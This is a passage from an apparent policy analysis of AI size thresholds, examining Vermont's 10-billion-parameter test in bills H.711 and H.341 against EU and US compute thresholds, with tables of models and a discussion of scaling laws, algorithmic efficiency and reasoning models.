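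This sequence addresses the complaint that compute thresholds burden harmless models, since a model above the threshold can still do well on the later tests. Hooker's complaint about dangerous models below the threshold remains, because nobody would be required to test them. Alerts from the AI Act's scientific panel are a partial solution. The California group cites them with approval and adds that governments should be able to replace a measure as well as change its value.

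## Which systems a 10-billion-parameter cut-off would catch

Two Vermont bills also joined several tests with "or", and one of those tests included a threshold of 10 billion parameters among its conditions. The threshold would have had very little effect on which systems the bills covered, and neither bill became law. It is still worth examining because 10 billion parameters is in the middle of the size range of models that companies now release.

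### The two bills

Representative Monique Priestley and eleven co-sponsors introduced the first bill, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.711* (2024), about ten weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The House referred it to the Committee on Commerce and Economic Development, which has no recorded meeting on it. LegiScan's *VT H0711* (2024) lists the bill as dead.

Priestley introduced a new bill in February 2025 with eight co-sponsors. The title of this bill, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.341* (2025), used the phrase "safety standards" instead of the first bill's "liability standards". The committee scheduled ten minutes for it on April 1, 2025, a day with 16 bills on the agenda, according to the Vermont General Assembly (2025). Priestley was the only listed witness. The bill died on May 29, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *VT H0341* (2025).

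The written record contains no reason for choosing 10 billion. H.341's section on legislative intent attributes the danger of AI systems to their "capabilities, potential for misuse or exploitation, and ability to unilaterally evolve", and does not mention size. The most likely explanation is that the drafters copied the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and replaced "tens of billions" with the lowest number the phrase could mean.

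H.341 defines a "dual-use foundational model" as a system that has at least 10 billion parameters and meets four conditions adapted from the order. The system is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision, has a wide range of uses, and performs, or could easily be made to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to economic security or to public health or safety.

The bill illustrates the last condition with the order's three examples: helping nonexperts obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control. It leaves out the order's rule that technical safeguards do not take a model outside the definition. A Vermont developer could therefore have argued that a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests does not "exhibit" the ability. If the developer had published the weights, the state could have answered that anyone can easily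 train the refusals away. That answer would have been weaker for a model kept on the company's own servers.

### What the threshold would have decided

H.341 places its duties on developers and deployers of "inherently dangerous" systems, and dual-use foundational models are only one of the three kinds. Another is "high-risk" systems, which the bill defines "regardless of the number of parameters". These include systems used as a controlling factor in decisions about jobs, housing or credit, and systems used in vehicles, in medical devices, in running critical infrastructure or to influence voters.

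The definition of the remaining kind, the "generative" system, has no size condition. It includes any system that can produce text, images, video, audio or similar content resembling its training data, as well as any AI agent, meaning a system that can carry out tasks autonomously for a user. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, qualifies, and on a literal reading, the feature that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard does too.

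The Vermont General Assembly's text imposes largely the same duties for all three kinds of system. Before release, a developer must test the system at least as strictly as the risk management framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides. A deployer must file a safety and impact assessment with the state before using the system in Vermont, and again every two years. Both must take reasonable care to avoid a long list of foreseeable harms to consumers, who could sue over violations. The one extra duty for high-risk systems is to report test results after one, six and twelve months. Small businesses, as defined by the federal Small Business Administration, are exempt from all these duties.

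A chatbot therefore has the same duties whether it has 2 billion parameters or 2 trillion. The threshold matters only for a system that meets the other four conditions for a dual-use foundational model and is neither generative nor high-risk. Very few existing systems seem to fit:

- ViT-22B, a Google model with 22 billion parameters, recognizes what is in a picture and does not produce pictures. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found no other non-generative vision model near the compute frontier. But Google trained it on labeled images, so it probably fails the self-supervision condition, and naming objects is not a dangerous task of the kind the bill describes.
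- AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which play the board game Go, were the first two models to exceed 10^23 FLOP, in 2017. Neither learned from broad data or has a wide range of uses.
- The protein model ESM2-15B has enough parameters and learned by self-supervision, but only from proteins. Researchers can also use it to propose new protein sequences, which would arguably make it generative.

Suppose a company trains a model on a broad mixture of text and software, and the model outputs only scores, not generated content. Customers use it to sort documents, search archives and rank the lines of a program by how likely they are to contain an exploitable flaw. It makes no consequential decisions, but it is very good at finding vulnerabilities. It would be a dual-use foundational model under H.341 if it had 12 billion parameters, but not if it had 9 billion.

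The company would still have obligations if it released the 9-billion-parameter version. A separate provision prohibits developers from releasing "an artificial intelligence system" that creates the listed foreseeable risks unless they mitigate those risks as far as possible, consider alternatives and disclose vulnerabilities. This provision probably applies to AI systems of every kind, because it is not limited to inherently dangerous systems as the neighboring clause is. If so, the threshold would determine only whether the company has to meet the NIST standard and the general duty of care for the scoring model, and whether its customers have to file assessments.

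The threshold could have become important if the committee had amended the bill. An obvious change would have been to remove the category under which keyboard suggestions counted as inherently dangerous. The 10-billion-parameter threshold would then have helped determine which chatbots Vermont regulated when nobody used them for a high-risk purpose.

### Sorting twelve models

The table applies the 10-billion-parameter threshold to twelve models, along with the compute thresholds of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. It does not cover the other four conditions that a model with more than 10 billion parameters would have to meet to count as a dual-use foundational model under H.341. "Est." marks an estimate or inference.

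| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | At least 10 billion parameters? | Highest compute threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | Same | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 | Yes | 10^23 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, proteins (2023) | 100 billion | Same | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | Yes | 10^23 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, images (2024) | 8 billion | Same | Not applicable | Under 10^23 | No | None |
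| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 8 billion | Same | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | Same | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | 10^23 |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | No figure | 2 × 10^23 (est.) | Total only | 10^23 (est.) |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Over 10 billion (est.) | Over 10 billion (est.) | No figure | 5 × 10^26 (est.) | Yes (est.) | 10^26 (est.) |
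| Nanbeige4.1-3B (2026) | 3 billion | Same | 23 trillion | 4 × 10^23 (est.) | No | 10^23 (est.) |
| Tiny Aya (2026) | 3.35 billion | Same | No figure | Over 10^23 (est.) | No | 10^23 (est.) |
| LFM2-24B-A2B (2026) | 24 billion | 2 billion | No figure | Over 10^23 (est.) | Total only | 10^23 (est.) |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (2026) | 397 billion | 17 billion | No figure | 10^23 to 10^25 (est.) | Yes | 10^23 (est.) |

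The compute figures for Stable Diffusion 3 and Llama 3.1 405B come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models. Most of the others come from multiplying six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens. The model names in the last two rows include both total and active parameters, so "397B-A17B" means 397 billion parameters in total, of which 17 billion are active.

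Qwen3.5-397B-A17B would pass 10^23 FLOP after training on about 1 trillion tokens, but it would need 98 trillion to reach 10^25. That is nearly three times the largest token count in the European Commission's examples, so the model's training compute almost certainly falls between those two figures. Tiny Aya would pass 10^23 FLOP after about 5 trillion tokens and LFM2-24B-A2B after about 8 trillion. Both probably passed it, because five of the six language models for which the Commission gives token counts used about 10 trillion or more.

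OpenAI used roughly 210,000 chip-hours to train gpt-oss-20b on Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If the chips averaged 30 percent of that speed, training took an estimated 2 × 10^23 operations. The total would fall below 10^23 only if they averaged less than about 13 percent, which would be unusually low.

Epoch AI describes the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A model with 10 billion active parameters would have needed more than 8,000 trillion tokens to use that much compute. Grok 4 must therefore be well above the threshold, whatever its exact size.

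### Where the thresholds disagree

GPT-3 has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta trained the Llama model on 50 times as many tokens and used more than twice the compute. A 10-billion-parameter threshold covers GPT-3, which OpenAI has since retired, and exempts Llama 3.1 8B. The 10^23 FLOP threshold covers both. Nanbeige4.1-3B probably took more compute to train than GPT-3, though it has less than a fiftieth of the parameters.

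A model can also exceed 10 billion parameters while staying below 10^23 FLOP, as ESM2-15B does. A dense model just above the parameter threshold stays below 10^23 FLOP only if it is trained on fewer than 1.7 trillion tokens, which was normal for language models in 2022 but is now unusual. A mixture-of-experts model can be trained on more tokens and still exceed only the parameter threshold, if the law counts total parameters. For example, a model built like LFM2-24B-A2B and trained on 5 trillion tokens would have more than twice the required parameters but use only 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

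Vermont's 10-billion-parameter cut-off catches many more of the twelve models than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Eight have at least 10 billion parameters in total, while only Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 4 exceed 10^25 FLOP. The six models that meet only the Vermont test include a protein model, a retired chatbot engine and gpt-oss-20b, which takes up little more than 10 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and can run on a good home computer. A legislator who wanted to regulate only "the largest AI models" would probably be surprised that the cut-off includes gpt-oss-20b.

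No model in the table combines more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute with fewer than 10 billion parameters. None is likely to appear soon, because a dense model with 10 billion parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. In practice, a language model that passes the EU threshold will therefore pass Vermont's as well. Epoch AI similarly judges that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, smaller versions of OpenAI's reasoning models, are probably below 10^25 FLOP because of their size.

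The amount of training compute that corresponds to 10 billion parameters depends on when the model was trained. A dense 10-billion-parameter model takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train on as many tokens as GPT-3 (2020), and 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 50 times as much, to train on as many as Llama 3.1 8B (2024). A fixed parameter threshold therefore becomes more lenient as training runs get longer, because developers can typically use more compute while staying just below it.

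Raising the parameter threshold would not make it cover the same models as the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, but Meta used more than eleven times as much compute to train Llama. A threshold of 500 billion parameters would cover DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama, while a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers Llama but not DeepSeek-V3.

### Which parameters to count

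H.341 does not define "parameter". It also uses the word to mean limits, in a question to deployers about whether the developer disclosed "the parameters for safe and intended use". The two meanings are easy to tell apart, but the drafters plainly did not treat the word as a technical term that needed care.

The choice between total and active parameters changes the result in two of the twelve cases. gpt-oss-20b and LFM2-24B-A2B are well above 10 billion on the total count and far below it on the active count. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B are above it on both. The bill's word "contains" favors the total count, because a system still contains an expert that is idle for a particular token. The total is also easier to check from a published file. Some designs have no single active count, because they use more experts for difficult tokens than for easy ones.

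Developers who calculate compute under the EU AI Act face less doubt about which parameters to count, because the established method uses active parameters. In *Thomson* (2026), the developers of two mixture-of-experts models describe the method this way and use it to cross-check a calculation from chip hours. They put the models at 1.6 × 10^23 and 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the systemic-risk tier. A Vermont court could not simply adopt the EU's choice, because the right count for estimating arithmetic is not evidence of what a legislature means by the size of a model.

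Whether embeddings count matters only for models near the threshold. An embedding table with 4,096 numbers for each of 250,000 tokens holds about 1 billion parameters, so a model advertised at 10.5 billion would have about 9.5 billion without it. A model "contains" its embeddings in the ordinary sense of the word, but a developer facing a lawsuit could point to researchers who leave them out of parameter counts.

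Replacing the executive order's "model" with "system" creates a larger problem, because a single product often contains several models. Stable Diffusion 3 is a good example. Its image-generating network has 8 billion parameters, but separate networks read the user's prompt first, and the largest of them, a text encoder called T5-XXL, has 4.7 billion. Together with two smaller encoders, the complete system has about 13.5 billion. Users can leave out T5-XXL to save memory, at some cost in how well the system handles text, and the total then drops to about 8.8 billion. If Vermont counted every network in the system, the same image generator would be above or below the threshold depending on how someone had installed it. (H.341 would cover it as a generative system in any case.)

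Adding up the networks' parameters follows the text most literally, since the bill refers to what the system contains. It also stops a developer from avoiding the cut-off by splitting a 15-billion-parameter product into two models of 7.5 billion. But the conditions about broad data and self-supervision describe a model's training, and they are hard to apply to a bundle whose parts different companies trained in different ways. Adding up could also cover an ordinary customer-service product that combines a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, a 3-billion-parameter speech recognizer and a 1-billion-parameter filter for abusive messages.

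A related question is whether an app "contains" a model that it reaches over the internet. Suppose a Vermont insurer builds a help desk that sends each question to a 400-billion-parameter model on another company's servers. The insurer's own software may have no parameters. H.341 requires a deployer's assessment to identify any "third-party artificial intelligence systems" the deployer relies on to operate its own. This suggests that the drafters saw the outside model as a separate system, so its parameters would not count toward the insurer's. But the bill defines a deployer as anyone who "uses or operates" a system, so the insurer would probably be a deployer of the outside model too.

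A short definition would settle most of these arguments. For example, the parameter count could be defined as the total number of distinct trained values in any one model, including embeddings and idle experts, with models trained to work together counted as one. The word "distinct" would prevent a company that runs a thousand copies of an 8-billion-parameter model from having to count 8 trillion parameters. People could still argue about which models were trained to work together, but those arguments would be narrower than the present ones.

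### How many models are above each compute threshold

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the model count for the 10^23 FLOP threshold, and the institute's list of the largest models gives the counts for 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

| Threshold | Models above it | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 | May 2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, plus 22 that might be | Mid-2025 |
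| 10^26 FLOP | 2 of those 33: Grok 3 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4 | Mid-2025 |

Grok 4 came later and is a third model above 10^26. The count at 10^25 is certainly out of date too. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 during 2024. If that pace had continued, the total would have reached about 70 by December 2026. This extrapolation would be too low if the pace has picked up.

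Growth at the lowest threshold is hard to measure. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the number a year later. But they also listed 86 models that might have exceeded the threshold, whose developers had not published enough detail to confirm it. If most of those models did exceed it, the number only about doubled over the year. Companies had built 71 of the 81 on their own and universities only two, so even this low threshold mostly covered industry.

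The totals also depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 shares an entry with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the same company made by training V3 further. A law that treated each released version separately would cover more models than these totals include. The count also leaves out models that companies have never announced.

The count of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. Eight of the models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure, and Epoch AI includes them because of their performance and their developers' resources. For many others, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese language model, took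 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly place it above the EU threshold.

The same difficulty arises at 10^26 with Claude Opus 4. The estimate in the list is 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the threshold. In its wider database, figures labelled "speculative" may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, which is more than the gap between the European and American thresholds. Grok 3 was therefore the only model that outsiders could be sure was above 10^26 in mid-2025.

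Projections also vary widely. In May 2025, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. New flagship models do not always add to this count. Epoch AI concluded that the final training run of GPT-5, OpenAI's main new model of 2025, used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which it had estimated at 6.4 × 10^25. By these estimates, GPT-5 was below the American threshold of 10^26, although an error of a factor of two could put it above.

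## Whether size still predicts what a model can do

A size threshold is useful only if models above it can generally do more than models below it. In 2020, a threshold based on either parameter count or training compute would have met that condition fairly well, because developers were increasing both together. The two no longer increase in step, and both now predict ability less well than they did.

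### The Chinchilla result

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers in 2020 to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Much of the industry took a similar approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but their developers trained all three on roughly 300 billion tokens.

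In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues tested the advice by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three analyses, they took nine compute budgets, divided each between model size and data in different ways, and looked for the lowest loss. The smallest models had too little capacity and the largest had seen too little data, so the best size was in between. The best size and number of tokens both grew roughly with the square root of compute, so multiplying compute by ten multiplied each by about 3.2.

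Part of the disagreement came from how Kaplan and colleagues set up their training runs. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues scheduled this reduction over the same length for every model and took some measurements partway through, which made shorter runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

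Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and they trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG across a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher.

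A threshold of 100 billion parameters would have covered all three older models and exempted Chinchilla, which outperformed them. Training compute was a better predictor of performance, but an imperfect one. By the usual formula, Megatron-Turing NLG took about one and a half times as much compute as Chinchilla and still performed worse. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the new balance between model size and training data increased compute efficiency 3.7-fold.

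### Why small models now get far more data

Training on twenty tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. It ignores the compute needed to use the model afterwards. A smaller dense model needs less compute for each token whenever somebody uses it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) says that using leading language models often takes substantially more compute than training them.

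Meta used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with about 77 billion parameters. That model would have needed almost ten times as much computation as the 8B model to process each token after training. After about 5 trillion tokens, the extra computation would have equaled the compute used for training.

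Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that shows how little Meta gave up. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, it is:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the error that even an ideal model would make, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. The table shows the formula's results for four real models and the 77-billion-parameter alternative.

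| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.95 |
| Alternative with the same compute as Llama 3.1 8B | 77 billion | 1.5 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.93 |

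The prediction in the Llama row is a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 500 billion tokens, and Meta also used different data. But the prediction holds up on MMLU, where Meta reports 66.7 percent for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, almost the same as Chinchilla's score. The Llama model has about a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters and took slightly more compute to train. A developer with this much compute can therefore train a model on either side of a 10-billion-parameter threshold with nearly the same predicted loss.

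### Idle experts

Mixture-of-experts designs also weaken the link between size and ability, because idle experts raise the total parameter count but hardly affect training compute. Google's experimental Switch Transformer had about 1.7 trillion parameters in 2021, more than four times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, a far more capable model from 2024. A test based on total parameters would still rank Switch Transformer higher.

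Abnar and colleagues found that the extra experts improve predictions for a given amount of compute. A total count therefore exaggerates what a model can do, while an active count leaves out experts that help it. It is less clear how much the extra experts help at large scale. Hoffmann and colleagues mention earlier work in which the advantage shrank as models grew, but they add that this work used a fixed number of training tokens and may have underestimated the benefit.

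### How fast the required compute is falling

Better methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. To estimate how fast the required compute falls, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Their statistical method finds the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark that best reproduce the scores. It can therefore compare models that nobody has run on the same test.

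They then measured how much ability rose with compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models, assuming that Meta used the same methods for every size in a generation. They attributed the improvement among leading models that extra compute did not explain to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, but this is very uncertain. One Llama generation implies a fourfold annual fall and another a twentyfold one, and the full range is from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

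In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used a regression to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer on 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Between early 2023 and late 2024, improvements shared across the field had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5, or by roughly three to four each year. Individual models varied far more than that. Even after the regression accounted for developer and release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th.

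EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen 3.5-fold a year since then, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at that time would take about 2.3 × 10^23 in December 2026. At the sixfold rate, it would take 4.6 × 10^22, which is below even the EU's lower threshold.

Both extrapolations probably go too far, because many improvements work best at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds a total gain of about 8-fold for tiny models that could be trained with 10^15 FLOP, compared with roughly 3,360-fold at the scale of leading models in 2023. Most of the larger figure comes from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, likewise describes many innovations as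 having little benefit or even being harmful at low compute. A developer far below a threshold may therefore gain less from new methods than the annual averages suggest.

### The falling price of a fixed score

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch AI article, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of using a model to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

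How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how new the achievement is. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics problems but 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles. The price of a newly reached score fell 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall figure of 5- to 10-fold a year.

These figures do not directly measure changes in training compute. A company can cut prices because chips have improved, competitors have appeared, or investors are covering its losses. The trend does show that an ability soon becomes available to people with little money, whether the cheaper model is above or below a training threshold.

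### Small models and old giants on the same test

*The New Moore's Law* repeats the widely quoted figure that the model size needed to reach a fixed score fell 142-fold in two years. The ratio comes from comparing Google's PaLM (2022) with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (2024), both of which scored above 60 percent on MMLU. The table shows that pair alongside two others.

| Older model | Newer model | Result on the same test | Reduction in parameters | Change in training compute |
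|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | Both above 60 percent on MMLU | 142-fold | About 34 times less |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | Llama 3.1 8B, 8 billion | 67.5 and 66.7 percent on MMLU | 9-fold | About 1.2 times more |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion | Minitron 4B, about 4 billion | 16.6 and 18.0 percent on MMLU-Pro | 5-fold | 50 times less, excluding the parent model |

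The last pair comes from Mertens and colleagues, who adjusted the scores for lucky guesses. It seems to show that training compute has lost predictive value faster than parameter count. But Nvidia made Minitron by pruning a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original. The original took more compute to train than Flan-UL2, so Minitron saves no compute over Flan-UL2 if the original's training is counted.

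All three newer models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Epoch AI found in a 2025 review that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on four measures. However, some models that fit on such a card, such as gpt-oss-20b, have well over 10 billion parameters, so this result does not show how far models below 10 billion trail the frontier.

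Models that match on one test may also differ on others. Developers can tune models to popular benchmarks, and Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Epoch AI regards this as one influence on its price trend, though too small to explain all of it. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on difficult mathematics problems, the efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, which suggests that some developers had concentrated on mathematics.

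Size may matter more for knowledge than for reasoning. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a hypothesis that models learn in discrete units, and that the number of units a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count. If so, a small model could match a much larger, older one on an exam but know fewer obscure facts.

Most of the improvement nevertheless seems to be general. Ho and colleagues' single ability score explained, on average, 71 percent of the variation in results on individual benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The exceptions were modest specializations, such as Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted at repairing software and worse at a test involving images. Even a broad index has limits as a guide to useful work, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 test in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met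 its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have improved models without changing their parameter counts by using reinforcement learning to teach them to write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers can also have a model try a problem many times and pick the best or most common answer.

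A compute threshold can count the operations used for reinforcement learning, since they are part of training. Recital 111 of the AI Act calls for counting the compute used by methods that enhance a model before release. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only the main training run, partly because later training added so little compute. That advice suits reasoning models less well, since reinforcement learning can be a much larger part of their training.

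Neither parameter counts nor training compute include the reasoning a model does when someone uses it. A dense 10-billion-parameter model needs about 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 10^15, a hundred times as many, though its parameter count and training compute are unchanged. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe accuracy as rising by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in this computation, until the model nears its limit. They also cite cases in which reasoning helped on tasks where making models larger had stopped helping.

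The next table combines ability scores from Ho and colleagues with Epoch AI's compute estimates given earlier. All the models except GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 reason at length before answering.

| Model | Ability score | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | Below 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 5 × 10^26 |
| o4-mini | 2.47 | Probably below 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
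| o1-mini | 2.16 | Probably below 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 2 × 10^25 |

GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the training compute, and o4-mini beat Claude Opus 4 even though it was probably below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The compute estimates are rough, but a twofold error would not change either comparison. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. Some of the faster growth may come from larger training runs and better data rather than from reasoning.

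In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that the thresholds in the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110 do not address computation at the time of use. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length, but these figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari also calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". This criticism is right if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but compute can still be necessary for a leading model even if it is not sufficient.

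### Compute at the frontier

The best statistical evidence that compute still predicts capability comes from Mertens and colleagues, who also found large efficiency gains among small models. At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to training compute. The top model in their data was Llama 2 70B in 2023 and GPT-4.5 in 2025. By their estimate, GPT-4.5 used 5,000 times as much compute, and they calculate that this increase alone could account for the entire improvement in score.

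Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 60 times Epoch AI's estimate. With Epoch AI's number, compute would have grown about 80-fold between the two models and would account for roughly 60 percent of the improvement in the same regression, still more than any other single factor. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the models whose compute they had taken from the same outside source, and scaling remained the dominant factor. They left out reasoning models, however, and say that progress at the frontier depends less on scale when those models are included.

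The companies with the most capable models still behave as if they need more and more compute. Anthropic and OpenAI made the top two models on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's reached nearly $10 billion in a single quarter. That spending covers serving customers as well as training, so it is only indirect evidence about training runs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also treats more compute, for both training and use, as the key to progress.

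Money and chips do not guarantee a leading model. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model now costs, and three of them have had little success for their money. This is consistent with compute working as a filter, since a regulator who looked only at the biggest spenders would find the leading developers along with some others.

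A developer's lead in performance may also be smaller than its advantage in resources. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic had the highest rating, 1,503 points, on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with less access to advanced chips, had 1,424. With a gap of that size, people would prefer the higher-rated model about 61 percent of the time.

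Training compute therefore still helps to predict where the most capable models will come from, but it is much less reliable for ranking them. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was close to the top in mid-2025 with comparatively little training compute. However, OpenAI had larger models that could have helped to train it, so its performance does not show that a developer with few chips could have done the same.

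### Which measure ages faster

Better methods and longer reasoning let models below any fixed parameter or compute threshold do more each year. A parameter threshold also becomes more lenient as developers train on more tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a dense model just below 10 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, has a loss of 2.10, worse than GPT-3's. Trained on 15 trillion tokens with the same method, it has a loss of 1.94, level with Chinchilla's. A developer who stays just below a compute threshold cannot do this, because training on more tokens would require a smaller model.

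More training data can improve a model of this size only up to a limit. The formula gives a loss of 1.92 at 36 trillion tokens and never less than 1.85, however much data the developer uses. Reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out, can also improve the model. Like extra data, it adds to training compute but not to the parameter count.

A compute threshold does age faster than a parameter threshold as a way to single out the newest leading models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year in the training compute of frontier models, while parameter counts have grown much more slowly. Only one or two models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in 2023, but dozens now do, some of them well behind the frontier. Raising the compute threshold would exclude many of those older models, whereas raising a parameter threshold would not fix the way it ranks models. A threshold of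 5 × 10^23 FLOP covers Llama 3.1 8B and exempts the weaker GPT-3, which no minimum parameter count can do because GPT-3 has more parameters.

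## Fine-tuned, distilled and modified models

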